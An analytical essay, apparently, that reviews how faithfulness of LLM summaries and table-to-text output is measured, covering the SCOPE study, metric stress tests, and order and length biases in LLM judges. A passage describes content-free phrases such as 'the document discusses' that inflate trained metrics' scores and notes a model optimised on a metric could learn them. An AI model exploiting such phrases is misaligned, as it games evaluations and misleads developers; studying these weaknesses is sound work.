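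The tie rule makes it possible to learn more from these counts. If raters followed it, and didn't penalise omissions, they chose SCOPE only when its text was faithful and the other wasn't. Pairs in which both texts were faithful, or both unfaithful, were ties. The difference between the two models' shares of faithful texts is then simply

40.0% − 15.2% = 24.8 percentage points,

with a 95% interval of about 13 to 37. The shares themselves remain unknown, because the ties mix two kinds of pair. If every tie was between unfaithful texts, SCOPE's share is 40.0% and the ordinary model's is 15.2%. If every tie was between faithful texts, the shares are 84.8% and 60.0%.

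Even the highest of these possible shares for the ordinary model is surprisingly low. In 2020, raters for *ToTTo* judged 76.2% of a much older BERT-based model's output faithful. Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B is unlikely to be worse, so the two groups of raters probably applied different standards. The earlier raters accepted a statement if either the table or one of the reference texts supported it. The SCOPE raters may also have counted omissions, or seen only the highlighted cells that the printed examples show. If they counted omissions, the 24.8 points do not measure faithfulness alone.

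Having only one rater per pair also makes it impossible to measure how consistently people applied the instructions. Raters can agree fairly well on ToTTo. In *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024), three annotators classified the errors in 60 outputs, some of them from Llama 2 models, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62. But they worked from detailed guidelines and spent about three hours each. If two people had judged each of SCOPE's 125 pairs, their agreement could have been compared with that figure.

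### Similar totals and agreement on individual pairs

Duong and colleagues point out that the human results closely match GPT-4's, and take this as further support for their method. Excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred SCOPE in 66% of pairs, which falls within the human raters' interval of 61% to 82%. But that interval is wide because the human sample was small, so a match was easier to get.

Matching totals also don't show that GPT-4 and the raters agreed on individual pairs. If their judgements were independent, they would still agree on

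0.350 × 0.400 + 0.473 × 0.448 + 0.177 × 0.152 ≈ 0.38,

or about 38% of pairs. The most they could agree on is found by taking the smaller share in each category:

0.350 + 0.448 + 0.152 = 0.95.

Kappa would be 0 in the independent case and about 0.92 in the best one. The totals even permit complete disagreement.

Very low agreement between GPT-4 and the raters is unlikely, since some errors are obvious. But because their instructions differed, they could plausibly reach similar totals while judging individual pairs differently. When both texts have errors, for example, raters might call a tie while GPT-4 prefers the text with the less serious error. When both texts are faithful, raters might prefer the fuller one while GPT-4 calls a tie. If these two kinds of pair were equally common, GPT-4 and the raters would report the same number of ties but agree on none of these pairs.

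Duong and colleagues probably had the data to measure how often GPT-4 agreed with the human raters. Their published p-value for GPT-4 on ToTTo fits a sample of all 7,700 test tables, which would include the 125 that the raters saw. A three-by-three table of GPT-4's choices against the raters' choices would have shown the rate of agreement. The published human check shows only that GPT-4 and the raters ranked the same one of two systems first, which two unrelated judges would do half the time.

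### The other datasets

Duong and colleagues also tested SCOPE on three more datasets of text generated from data, and on three of summaries. FeTaQA contains questions about Wikipedia tables, SAMSum contains chat conversations, and PubMed contains medical studies. There was no human evaluation on any of these. For Llama-2-7B the results were:

| Dataset | NLI score or AlignScore | BLEU or ROUGE-L | GPT-4: win / tie / loss (%) | Win share without ties |
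|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 92.6 → 94.6 | 41.8 → 38.7 | 11.0 / 84.8 / 4.2 | 73% |
| FeTaQA | 39.1 → 43.0 | 39.7 → 39.0 | 30.0 / 45.5 / 24.5 | 55% |
| WebNLG | 79.4 → 83.4 | 48.4 → 48.2 | 29.9 / 55.9 / 14.2 | 68% |
| SAMSum | 80.7 → 83.7 | 45.2 → 42.2 | 58.1 / 8.4 / 33.5 | 63% |
| XSum | 56.3 → 65.1 | 34.9 → 27.6 | 61.0 / 2.6 / 36.3 | 63% |
| PubMed | 46.9 → 58.2 | 24.6 → 24.0 | 74.5 / 2.8 / 22.8 | 77% |

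The PubMed row swaps the published figures of 22.75% ties and 2.75% losses, which are almost certainly the wrong way round. The published p-value depends on the wins, the losses and the number of pairs. If SCOPE lost 22.75% of comparisons, that p-value would require about 655 pairs, which fits the percentages for the other methods on PubMed. If it lost 2.75%, the p-value would require only about 270. SCOPE did well on PubMed either way, but with the corrected figures it lost more than a fifth of the comparisons.

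The size of a metric's gain is a poor guide to how strongly GPT-4 prefers SCOPE's outputs. On E2E, the NLI score rose by only two points, but GPT-4 preferred SCOPE in 73% of the pairs where it chose a winner. On FeTaQA, the NLI score rose by four points and PARENT recall rose from 78.7 to 83.4, but GPT-4 preferred SCOPE only slightly more than half the time. That small lead is still unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001).

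One reason may be that FeTaQA is a question-answering task, so repeating more of the data doesn't necessarily make the answer better. One question asks how large the lake Pihlajavesi is, and the data also include its rank, 6. The ordinary model added that it is the sixth largest lake in Finland, although the country isn't in the printed data. SCOPE gave only the area, and GPT-4 preferred that answer. The NLI score should be low for both answers, because the ordinary model's adds the country and SCOPE's leaves out the rank.

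The two metrics can also move in opposite directions. When Duong and colleagues used the larger Llama-2-13B on E2E, PARENT recall rose from 86.4 to 87.4, but the NLI score fell from 93.4 to 91.6, a statistically significant drop (p ≈ 0.01). SCOPE's texts may have covered more of the data while adding more unsupported details, or expressed the data in ways that the entailment model misclassified. A separate score for additions would help distinguish these explanations. There are no GPT-4 ratings for these texts, because GPT-4 judged only the output of Llama-2-7B.

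The share of ties ranges from 3% on XSum to 85% on E2E. E2E's restaurant descriptions are short and simple, so two models will often produce equally good ones. The 3% on XSum is hard to reconcile with the one-error rule, because many pairs should contain two unfaithful summaries and therefore be ties. In those pairs, GPT-4 must usually have picked the less unfaithful summary. Its 25-point margin for SCOPE on XSum therefore can't be read as a difference in the share of faithful outputs, though the raters' margin on ToTTo perhaps can.

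### Copying from the source

SCOPE's AlignScore on XSum rose by almost nine points, while its ROUGE-L fell by more than seven. Duong and colleagues suggest that BLEU and ROUGE may fall because SCOPE departs from ordinary fine-tuning and avoids irrelevant content. This is plausible for XSum, whose references contain many unsupported additions, because a model that stops making such additions will share fewer words with the references.

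But Duong and colleagues also noticed that SCOPE tends to quote the article directly, which would have much the same effect on both scores. Copied words almost always follow from the source, so AlignScore rises, and XSum's references are heavily rephrased, so ROUGE-L falls. One article reports the football manager Lee Johnson's comments after a defeat:

| Model | Summary | ROUGE-L | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
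| Ordinary fine-tuning | Johnson is "ashamed" of his side's form after losing 2-0 at Nottingham Forest (shortened) | 42.1 | 4.0 |
| SCOPE | Johnson "hurts" to be "ashamed" of his side's "horrendous" run but thinks they can recover (shortened) | 21.9 | 86.5 |

The ordinary model gave a score of 2-0, which was not in the source. SCOPE avoided this error by assembling its sentence from words copied from the source, but the sentence is barely grammatical.

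Copying is a legitimate and easy way to be faithful. *FEQA* (2020) reports that summarisers that copy whole sentences are largely faithful, and that errors become more frequent as models rephrase more. It is therefore useful to know whether a new method is more faithful than an old one at the same level of copying. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) shows that a method can, in principle, be more faithful without copying more. It used human judgements to choose among the outputs of models that copied to different degrees, and the resulting summaries were more faithful than the baseline's and about equally abstractive.

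Duong and colleagues don't report how much SCOPE copied. *BLooP* (2026) does measure copying for its own method, which favours word pairs from the source. It takes the words that appear in the reference summaries but not in the articles, and measures what share of them the model's summaries also use. For a Llama model on CNN and Daily Mail articles, the method reduced this share from 4.0% to 2.0%, and the share for new word pairs from 3.5% to 1.5%. *BLooP* calls the loss of abstractiveness modest, though both shares fell by half or more. With the same figures for SCOPE, readers could judge how much of its nine-point gain came from copying.

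Duong and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on general instructions instead of XSum, and its summaries of XSum articles had an AlignScore of 84.7, far above SCOPE's 65.1. Training on XSum's references seems to have lowered faithfulness much more than SCOPE raised it, although the general model may also have copied more from the articles. Its ROUGE-L was only 19.5. Applying SCOPE to the general model raised its AlignScore by just about two points, to 86.6.

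Metrics often disagree about training methods like these. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested three methods, all of which improved AlignScore and an LLM's ratings. BARTScore, which is based on the probability that the language model BART assigns to a text, usually got worse. The researchers suspect that BARTScore is unsuitable for models trained in these ways. They may be right, as Duong and colleagues may be about ROUGE, but without human labels for the texts concerned, such an explanation can't be tested and could be used to dismiss any metric that falls.

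### Tuning on the reported metrics

Duong and colleagues chose α separately for each model and dataset, taking the value with the highest NLI score or AlignScore on a validation set. They tuned the competing methods in the same way, so the tuning gave SCOPE no advantage. But choosing settings by a metric also favours those that score well because of the metric's mistakes, and testing on new texts doesn't reveal this if the same metric scores them. The gains in NLI score and AlignScore are therefore weaker evidence than GPT-4's judgements, which weren't used for tuning.

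AlignScore also failed a simple check in the same study. Duong and colleagues scored the deliberately flawed XSum summaries at increasing values of α. At high values the summaries have nothing to do with the article, so the score should approach zero. Instead it fell, rose slightly, and levelled off above zero. They attribute this to AlignScore not having been tested on irrelevant text.

SCOPE's results also depend on β, which controls the strength of the preference training. On XSum's validation set, lowering β from 5 to 0.1 raised AlignScore from 57.5 to 65.4 but lowered ROUGE-L from 33.8 to 30.7. The size of SCOPE's gain therefore depends on how far a developer lets the summaries depart from the references.

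### A second test with other scorers

Researchers at Apple later tested SCOPE with scorers that its developers had not used. Hu, Koppula and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization*, applied its preference training to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer model that already follows instructions, and left out the initial fine-tuning stage. The scores hardly changed:

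| Dataset | MiniCheck | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | 0.701 → 0.713 | 4.16 → 4.14 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.715 → 0.721 | 4.45 → 4.43 |
| SAMSum | 0.437 → 0.440 | 4.17 → 4.17 |

SCOPE was designed for models already fine-tuned on a particular dataset, and Hu and colleagues skipped that stage, so their result doesn't refute the original ones. It is consistent with the small gain Duong and colleagues found for their general-purpose model. SCOPE may mostly undo the harm that fine-tuning on noisy references causes, in which case a model that never had such training has little to gain.

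Hu and colleagues also reused the human instructions from the SCOPE study for their own training method, with two useful changes. They removed the word "omit", and they asked about general quality separately. Six raters compared summaries of 80 XSum articles by the trained model and the original one:

| Question | Trained model wins | Tie | Original model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more faithful? | 24% | 75% | 1% |
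| Which is the better summary? | 31% | 41% | 28% |

The trained model was clearly ahead on faithfulness but almost level on quality, so asking only which summary was better would have hidden most of the improvement.

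## Controlled edits that test metrics and an LLM rater

SCOPE's higher AlignScore on XSum could reflect fewer errors or more copying. Ramprasad and Wallace avoided this ambiguity by editing summaries in known ways and comparing the scores before and after. They tested five metrics (QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval) and an LLM rater, GPT-4o-mini, which they prompted to score a summary's consistency with its source. UniEval is a trained model that evaluates a text by answering yes-or-no questions about it.

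### Earlier tests with inserted errors

*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) inserted up to three errors into reference summaries from three datasets. When the errors were incorrect entities, such as wrong names, in XSum summaries, the average score of FEQA, a question-answering metric, fell from 27.9 to 23.2, 20.1 and 15.8 as the number of errors rose. But on 250 XSum summaries written by a model, FEQA's correlation with the level of error was 0.04, though it should have been clearly negative. Averages over hundreds of summaries can fall steadily even if the scores of single summaries are very noisy. The model's errors may also have been harder to detect than the inserted ones.

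In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) applied four kinds of edit to six sets of sentences. FactCC was 86% accurate on the 503 sentences its developers had labelled. When a program replaced verbs or adjectives with their opposites, FactCC accepted 87% of the resulting false sentences. Its accuracy hardly changed when the program swapped names, an edit already included in its training data.

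Chen and colleagues then retrained FactCC on half its original data, with and without 35,000 edited examples. The extra examples raised the share of antonym errors it caught from 9% to 80%. On four sets of unedited summary sentences, its accuracy changed by only −0.2 to +4.4 points. Training can therefore raise a metric's score on a particular test of edited errors without improving it much on real summaries.

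### Easy and hard summaries

To test how well surface features predict human labels, Ramprasad and Wallace first trained a small neural network on features such as the share of word pairs and names that also occur in the source, the similarity of the closest source sentence, and the relative lengths of the two texts. They then applied it to newer texts, most of them written by LLMs. They called a text "easy" if the network predicted its label confidently and correctly, "hard" if the prediction was confident but wrong, and "medium" if the prediction was among the least confident fifth.

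Suppose a hospital letter says that a patient did not need surgery, but the summary says "The patient did need surgery." This error would probably be hard to detect because almost every word in the summary matches the letter.

All six scorers separated faithful from unfaithful texts best when the texts were easy, and substantially worse when they were hard. The performance of QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply even on medium texts, while that of UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini declined less.

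Some of this decline would occur even for a scorer that ignored surface features, because hard texts are more likely to be mislabelled. Suppose 5% of the human labels are wrong and the network predicts the true label for 80% of texts. Ignoring the confidence rule, the hard texts would be the 230 out of every 1,000 where its prediction differs from the recorded label, and 40 of those labels would be wrong. That is about 17% of the hard labels, compared with 1% of the easy ones, so even a perfect scorer would appear to do worse on hard texts. But labelling mistakes affect every scorer, so the steeper falls of QuestEval and SummaC-Conv are better evidence of reliance on surface features than the decline across all six.

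### Corrections and harmless rewording

The next test used summaries from GenAudit, a dataset in which people corrected unfaithful summaries with as few changes as possible. Ramprasad and Wallace also had a GPT model rewrite the uncorrected summaries in eight ways, such as paraphrasing them, simplifying them or reordering their sentences. A good scorer should give the corrected summary a higher score than the uncorrected one, and its score should stay about the same for the rewrites.

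Only GPT-4o-mini consistently responded to corrections without also responding to edits that corrected nothing. Scores from QuestEval and SummaC-Conv didn't meaningfully improve after corrections. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck responded to corrections, but also to some edits that corrected nothing.

One such edit added an unrelated sentence from the source. This raised most metrics' scores about as much as a real correction did, or more. Averaging can explain much of this. Suppose a summary's three sentences score 0.85, 0.85 and 0.40, for a mean of 0.70. Correcting the last sentence so that it scores 0.70 raises the mean to 0.80. Adding a copied sentence that scores 1.00 instead raises the mean to 0.78 but leaves the error in place. The metric may have judged each sentence reasonably well, so this result is stronger evidence against averaging than for reliance on surface cues.

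MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to summaries rewritten with negations. In one example, "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" was rewritten to say that the author did not realise the test was not on the day they thought. The two sentences mean the same thing, so a lower score is an error in the metric.

Other rewrites may have contained real errors. Ramprasad and Wallace checked only some by hand and believe errors were rare. They name GPT-4 as the rewriter in the main text, but an appendix lists GPT-4o-mini, which was also the rater. If GPT-4o-mini did both jobs, it may have missed its own errors when rating, which would make it look more stable than it is.

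Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, ran a similar test on long documents, without an LLM rater. GPT-4o rewrote summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. An entailment model checked each rewrite for contradictions with the original summary and found few, except in the rewrites with negations. Mujahid and colleagues argue that many of the contradictions found there were false alarms, because the model checked one sentence at a time. MiniCheck and UniEval again had trouble with negation, but some of their lower scores may have been correct.

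This check would also miss additions that contradict nothing. In one published example, the original summary says a Greek minister's decision rested on a draft ministerial decision, which followed a proposal by an army board. GPT-4o's simplified version says the draft came from the board, a small change that the original doesn't support.

MiniCheck, AlignScore and BARTScore were all less stable on the legal summaries than on the others. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that legal language is harder for the metrics. The average scores of the original, human-written summaries suggest another explanation:

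| Metric | Computer science | Science fiction | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| MiniCheck | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| AlignScore | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| UniEval | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

These scores come from the setting that gave each metric the most context around the retrieved source sentences. The first three metrics score most of the non-legal summaries so low that rewording can hardly reduce the scores further, which explains some of their apparent stability. UniEval, whose scores are high on all three datasets, was sensitive to rewording on all three.

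Paraphrasing also affects scores outside these artificial tests. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia evaluated five metrics on 11 datasets and found a bias against heavily paraphrased outputs.

### Empty phrases

To find text that raises scores, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs characteristic of the 20% of summaries that each metric scored highest. From these they built the phrase "the document discusses", which is not a complete sentence. They also wrote an assertion for each metric, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses." Neither the phrase nor the assertions add any information from the source.

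The phrases alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a human correction did. This gain was often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed.

| Scorer | Human correction | Unrelated source sentence | Empty phrase |
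|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | No clear rise | Little change | Little change |
| SummaC-Conv | No clear rise | Rises | Rises |
| UniEval | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| AlignScore | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| MiniCheck | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises | Little change | Little change |

QuestEval's stability is no advantage, since its scores don't respond to corrections either.

Ramprasad and Wallace also print some examples, which they describe as cherry-picked. The last column below is the simple average of the two separate scores.

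| Metric | Claim | Claim alone | Phrase alone | Together | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Water has "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | Byte pair encoding helps confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4's UK release date | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

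For MiniCheck and UniEval, averaging accounts for the whole increase. For AlignScore and SummaC-Conv, the combined score is higher than the average, so the phrase may also have affected how they scored the claim. Averaging can't explain why a fragment with no content scores 0.98 by itself, which is the clearest sign in the study that a trained metric is responding to wording rather than to whether the source supports the text.

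Ramprasad and Wallace chose these unusual phrases because similar wording occurred in high-scoring summaries, so the results don't imply that ordinary filler raises scores by the same amount. They defend testing unusual inputs because developers offer these metrics for arbitrary pairs of source and summary. The weakness matters most when someone competes on a metric or trains a model to maximise it, because the model could learn to produce such phrases without anyone intending it.

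### Sources that contradict common knowledge

A different weakness of an LLM rater is that it may judge a statement by facts learned in training instead of by the source. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace used ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs facts from Wikipedia with false versions and with documents altered to support them. The table shows the design with an invented example.

| Source | "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" | "Marie Curie was born in Vienna" |
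|---|---|---|
| Real article, which gives Warsaw | Supported | Unsupported |
| Altered article, which gives Vienna | Unsupported | Supported |

A rater that uses only the source should prefer the supported summary just as strongly in both rows. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases with real articles and 3.1% with altered ones. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries was also much smaller with altered articles.

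Ramprasad and Wallace don't give the number of cases, but a rate of 0.2% requires at least about 400. With 400 cases, there would be about 12 reversals with altered articles and one with real articles, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The cause is less certain. For example, if an altered article still mentioned Warsaw somewhere, the rater could prefer the true summary because of the source rather than its own knowledge.

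A rate of 3% is also small for a test designed to produce this error. In the abstract of the published version, Ramprasad and Wallace suggest that the rater probably relies more on its own knowledge than on the source. If it did, it would probably have preferred the true summary in most of the altered cases, but it did so in only one out of 32.

However, the 3% counts only reversals, so it leaves out ties, where the rater fails to tell the two summaries apart. A small gap between the scores can also cause errors when a developer uses a fixed cut-off to accept or reject summaries. The test also covers only sources that contradict common knowledge. A more common problem is a true detail that the source doesn't mention, such as "amoxicillin" in the patient example, and a rater could be more lenient about such details.

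### Newer judges and false answer keys

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 LLM judges on the related task of marking answers to questions against an answer key. They replaced the correct answer in the key with a false one, either a random answer of the same type or a plausible mistake written by GPT-5. In one example, the key gives the number of University of California campuses as 126 instead of 10, so the judge should accept "126" and reject "10".

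The table shows results for science questions with random false answers in the key.

| Judge | Accepts the false answer that matches the key | Accepts the true answer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o accepted supported and unsupported answers about equally often, so its verdicts were useless for telling them apart here. It rejected the unsupported answer in all but 14.5% of pairs, so it can't have preferred that answer in more than 14.5%. A low rate of such reversals, like GPT-4o-mini's 3%, can therefore hide a much larger failure to distinguish the two kinds of answer.

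GPT-4o's main mistake was to reject false answers that matched the answer key. For faithfulness, the equivalent would be marking a summary as unfaithful because it accurately repeats an error in the source. GPT-4o rejected some of the false answers because they were chosen at random and looked strange. When the false answers were plausible, it accepted 60.5% of those that matched the key.

GPT-5 nearly avoided this problem, which Lee and colleagues call a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. Its overall accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, compared with up to 48.7 for GPT-4o. It accepted 8.2% of the unsupported true answers in the table, but its own knowledge probably explains only part of that, because it also accepted 4.8% of false answers when the key was correct. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B improved greatly on supported false answers but accepted more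 of the unsupported true ones, which is the more worrying error for someone trying to catch unsupported additions.

Changing the instructions helped GPT-4o only partly. When the false answers in the key were random, telling it to ignore its own knowledge reduced its loss of accuracy on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning did help when the false answers were plausible. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which this reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in every case GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the key.

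Lee and colleagues tested only question answering and don't claim that summary raters fail the same way. An answer key is often a word or two, and a judge could easily assume that a strange one is a mistake. But an altered article presents the false fact in context, which may give a rater more reason to accept it.

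## LLM judges choosing between two answers to the same source

Lee and colleagues' judges marked one answer at a time. Developers often compare the faithfulness of two systems by showing an LLM judge a text from each and asking it to choose, as Duong and colleagues did with GPT-4. The choice can depend on the order of the texts, their length and their formatting, none of which affects whether the source supports them.

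### How a pairwise comparison works

The judge gets the source, the question or instruction, two texts labelled A and B, and a criterion for choosing between them. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) define a text as faithful if the source supports all its factual information. They tell the judge not to favour a text for its position or length, and to give reasons before answering A or B. Many other prompts allow a tie. Without that option, a judge that finds two texts equally faithful has to choose one for some other reason.

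Stating a criterion doesn't guarantee that the judge will apply it. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and human annotators both failed to count redundant information as a fault in fluency, although their instructions required it.

The order in which the judge sees the two answers can affect its verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. Running each comparison once, in random order, requires half as many judgments.

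Suppose a judge compares texts from systems P and Q on 100 sources, seeing each pair in both orders. It picks P's text both times for 40 sources, Q's both times for 20, and whichever text comes first for the other 40.

| Procedure | P wins | Tie | Q wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, conflicts count as ties | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| One run, P always first | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| One run, P always second | 40 | 0 | 60 |
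| One run, random order (expected) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

If the judge always sees the same system's answer first, the researcher's choice of that system can decide which one wins. Even when the judge sees both orders, the win rate depends on how ties are counted. If system P wins 40% of comparisons, ties 40% and loses 20%, its win rate is 40% of all comparisons, 60% if each tie counts as half a win, or 67% if ties are left out. Two published win rates are therefore comparable only if the researchers treated order and ties in the same way.

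### Early tests against human preferences

The first evidence for LLM judges came from texts that had no source. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) gave a language model the same instructions, story fragments and questions as human raters, and the model's ratings were similar to those of experts. Zheng and colleagues then tested pairwise judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

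Zheng and colleagues also found large order effects. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. When their verdicts changed with the order, all three judges usually favoured whichever answer came first. To test the effect of length, the researchers added a reworded copy of the list to each of 23 answers that contained one. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred 21 of the 23 padded answers to the originals, and GPT-4 preferred two.

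Agreement of 80% on general preference doesn't establish agreement on faithfulness. A typical MT-Bench task is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, which a person can judge by its style and usefulness without checking it against a source. *JudgeBench*, a 2024 benchmark for LLM judges, similarly argues that crowd workers' preferences are a poor guide to which answer is correct on difficult tasks.

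People can prefer the less faithful text even when there is a source. Xu and colleagues reanalysed 411 pairs of summaries that people had rated for faithfulness and, separately, for overall quality. In 94% of pairs, the summary with the higher overall rating was at least as faithful as the other. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that people put faithfulness first, but the two summaries had equal faithfulness scores in 301 of the pairs. In the other 110, people gave the less faithful summary the higher overall rating about 25 times (the remaining 6% of all pairs), which is more than a fifth of the time. An LLM judge that reproduced their preferences perfectly would also choose the less faithful summary in those pairs.

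### Pairs with a stated order of criteria

Xu and colleagues built ContextualJudgeBench to test judges on texts that have a source. It contains 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries, in eight groups of about 250. The judge should apply four criteria in order:

1. If one text declines to answer and the other answers, the judge should prefer the refusal only if the source lacks the answer.
2. If both texts answer, the more faithful one is better.
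3. If they are equally faithful, the more complete one is better.
4. If they are also equally complete, the more concise one is better.

This order separates omissions from faithfulness, which the instructions for human raters in the SCOPE study did not do. Each group of pairs tests one criterion, and the two texts in a pair are supposed to be equal on the earlier criteria.

Two of the groups test faithfulness. For the question-answering group, Xu and colleagues took some pairs from datasets in which people had marked errors. For other pairs, they used an existing answer as the faithful one and had a language model write an unfaithful alternative. The prompt allowed this alternative to be a correct answer to the question, as long as it was unfaithful to the source. Such pairs test whether a judge rejects statements that are true but unsupported by the source, like "amoxicillin" in the patient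 example. Xu and colleagues then reviewed the pairs by hand.

One question is whether Star Wars was a book or a film first. According to the source, the book is the novelisation of the 1977 film but came out in November 1976, so the preferred answer is that the book came first. A judge that relies on the word "novelisation", or on information about the film from its training data, could easily choose the other answer.

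All the summary pairs come from human annotations, and the errors in the summaries can be subtle. For example, one article reports that Mary Kay Letourneau Fualaau, a former teacher, plans to teach again, but the worse summary says that "they" plan to, which wrongly includes her husband. The sources for the summaries are also longer, averaging 1,754 tokens compared with 414 for the questions.

### Accuracy in both orders

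Each judge sees every pair in both orders. Its consistent accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the better text both times. A judge that flips a coin each time has a 25% chance of being right twice, so Xu and colleagues use 25% as the level for guessing. This is a low baseline, because a judge that always followed an irrelevant feature, such as the alphabetical order of the opening words, would pick the same text in both orders and score about 50%.

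The table gives consistent accuracy on the faithfulness pairs, and the last column gives the average over all eight groups. The RAGAS tool prompts a language model to score answers one at a time, and MiniCheck-7B is a larger version of the MiniCheck model described earlier.

| Judge | Question answering | Summaries | All eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | 27.2% | 32.0% | 27.3% |
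| GPT-4o-mini | 45.6% | 42.4% | 38.8% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 60.8% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 50.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.0% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| o3-mini | 76.4% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| o1 | 84.4% | 59.2% | 55.3% |
| RAGAS | 78.8% | 54.4% | – |
| MiniCheck-7B | 83.2% | 70.4% | – |

With 250 pairs in each group, most of these figures have a margin of error of about six points, so the difference between o1 and o3-mini on summaries may be due to chance. Prometheus-2 and SFRJudge are models trained specifically as judges. SFRJudge-70B did better than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on summaries but worse on question answering, and o1 and o3-mini beat it on both. All the general models did worse on summaries than on question answering. Longer sources and smaller differences between the texts probably contribute, and some human labels may be wrong.

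MiniCheck has an advantage in this comparison because it scores each text separately, so the order can't change its result and guessing would get 50%. It is fairer to use o1's accuracy in a single order. When the better text came second, o1 was right on 90.0% of the question-answering pairs and 66.8% of the summary pairs. That beats MiniCheck on question answering but not on summaries, even though this order should have helped o1, since OpenAI's models tended to choose the second text.

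Confusion about the criteria explains little of the difficulty. When Xu and colleagues told o1 to prioritise faithfulness and left out the rest of the ranked criteria, its consistent accuracy rose only from 84.4% to 85.2% on answers and from 59.2% to 61.2% on summaries. The same change raised its accuracy on concise answers from 15.3% to 64.3%, so it could follow a simpler instruction. Combining judges didn't help much either, since a majority vote of three rarely beat the best of the three.

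### When the order changes the verdict

Xu and colleagues also report "optimistic accuracy", the share of pairs on which a judge is right in at least one order. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share on which the judge is wrong both times. For two judges, averaged over all eight groups, the figures imply:

| Judge | Right in both orders | Verdict depends on order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
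| o1 | 55.3% | 13.0% | 31.7% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 32.6% | 40.5% | 26.9% |
| Coin flips | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first text | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Order was a serious problem for OffsetBias, a small trained judge, but most of o1's failures were wrong choices it made in both orders, which swapping the order would not reveal. Xu and colleagues suggest that training a model as a judge may raise its potential, because OffsetBias has a higher optimistic accuracy than o1 (73.1% against 68.3%). This is a mistake, since optimistic accuracy counts a judge as correct if it picks the right answer in either order. Coin flips would get 75%, and always picking the first answer would get 100%.

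Later results also show that a judge can be consistent without being accurate. *JudgePanel* (2026) tested CompassJudger2-7B, another trained judge, on several general benchmarks. It gave the same verdict in both orders on 93.5% of pairs from RewardBench but 72.4% of pairs from PPE, so the size of the order effect depends on the pairs as well as the judge. On PPE it was right in both orders 34.9% of the time, so more than half of its consistent verdicts were wrong.

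### Length

Xu and colleagues found that judges did worse as sources and responses got longer. They also found that judges did better when the correct response was the longer one and worse when it was much shorter, which they attribute to a bias towards longer responses.

But that comparison mixes all eight groups. Many of the pairs with a much shorter correct choice test conciseness, and they may be harder for other reasons. In the question-answering pairs that test conciseness, the better answer averages 116 tokens and the worse one 281. In the faithfulness groups, the average lengths are nearly equal, at 99 and 101 tokens for answers and 97 and 91 for summaries. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that judges have a length preference in general than that this preference affects their judgements of faithfulness.

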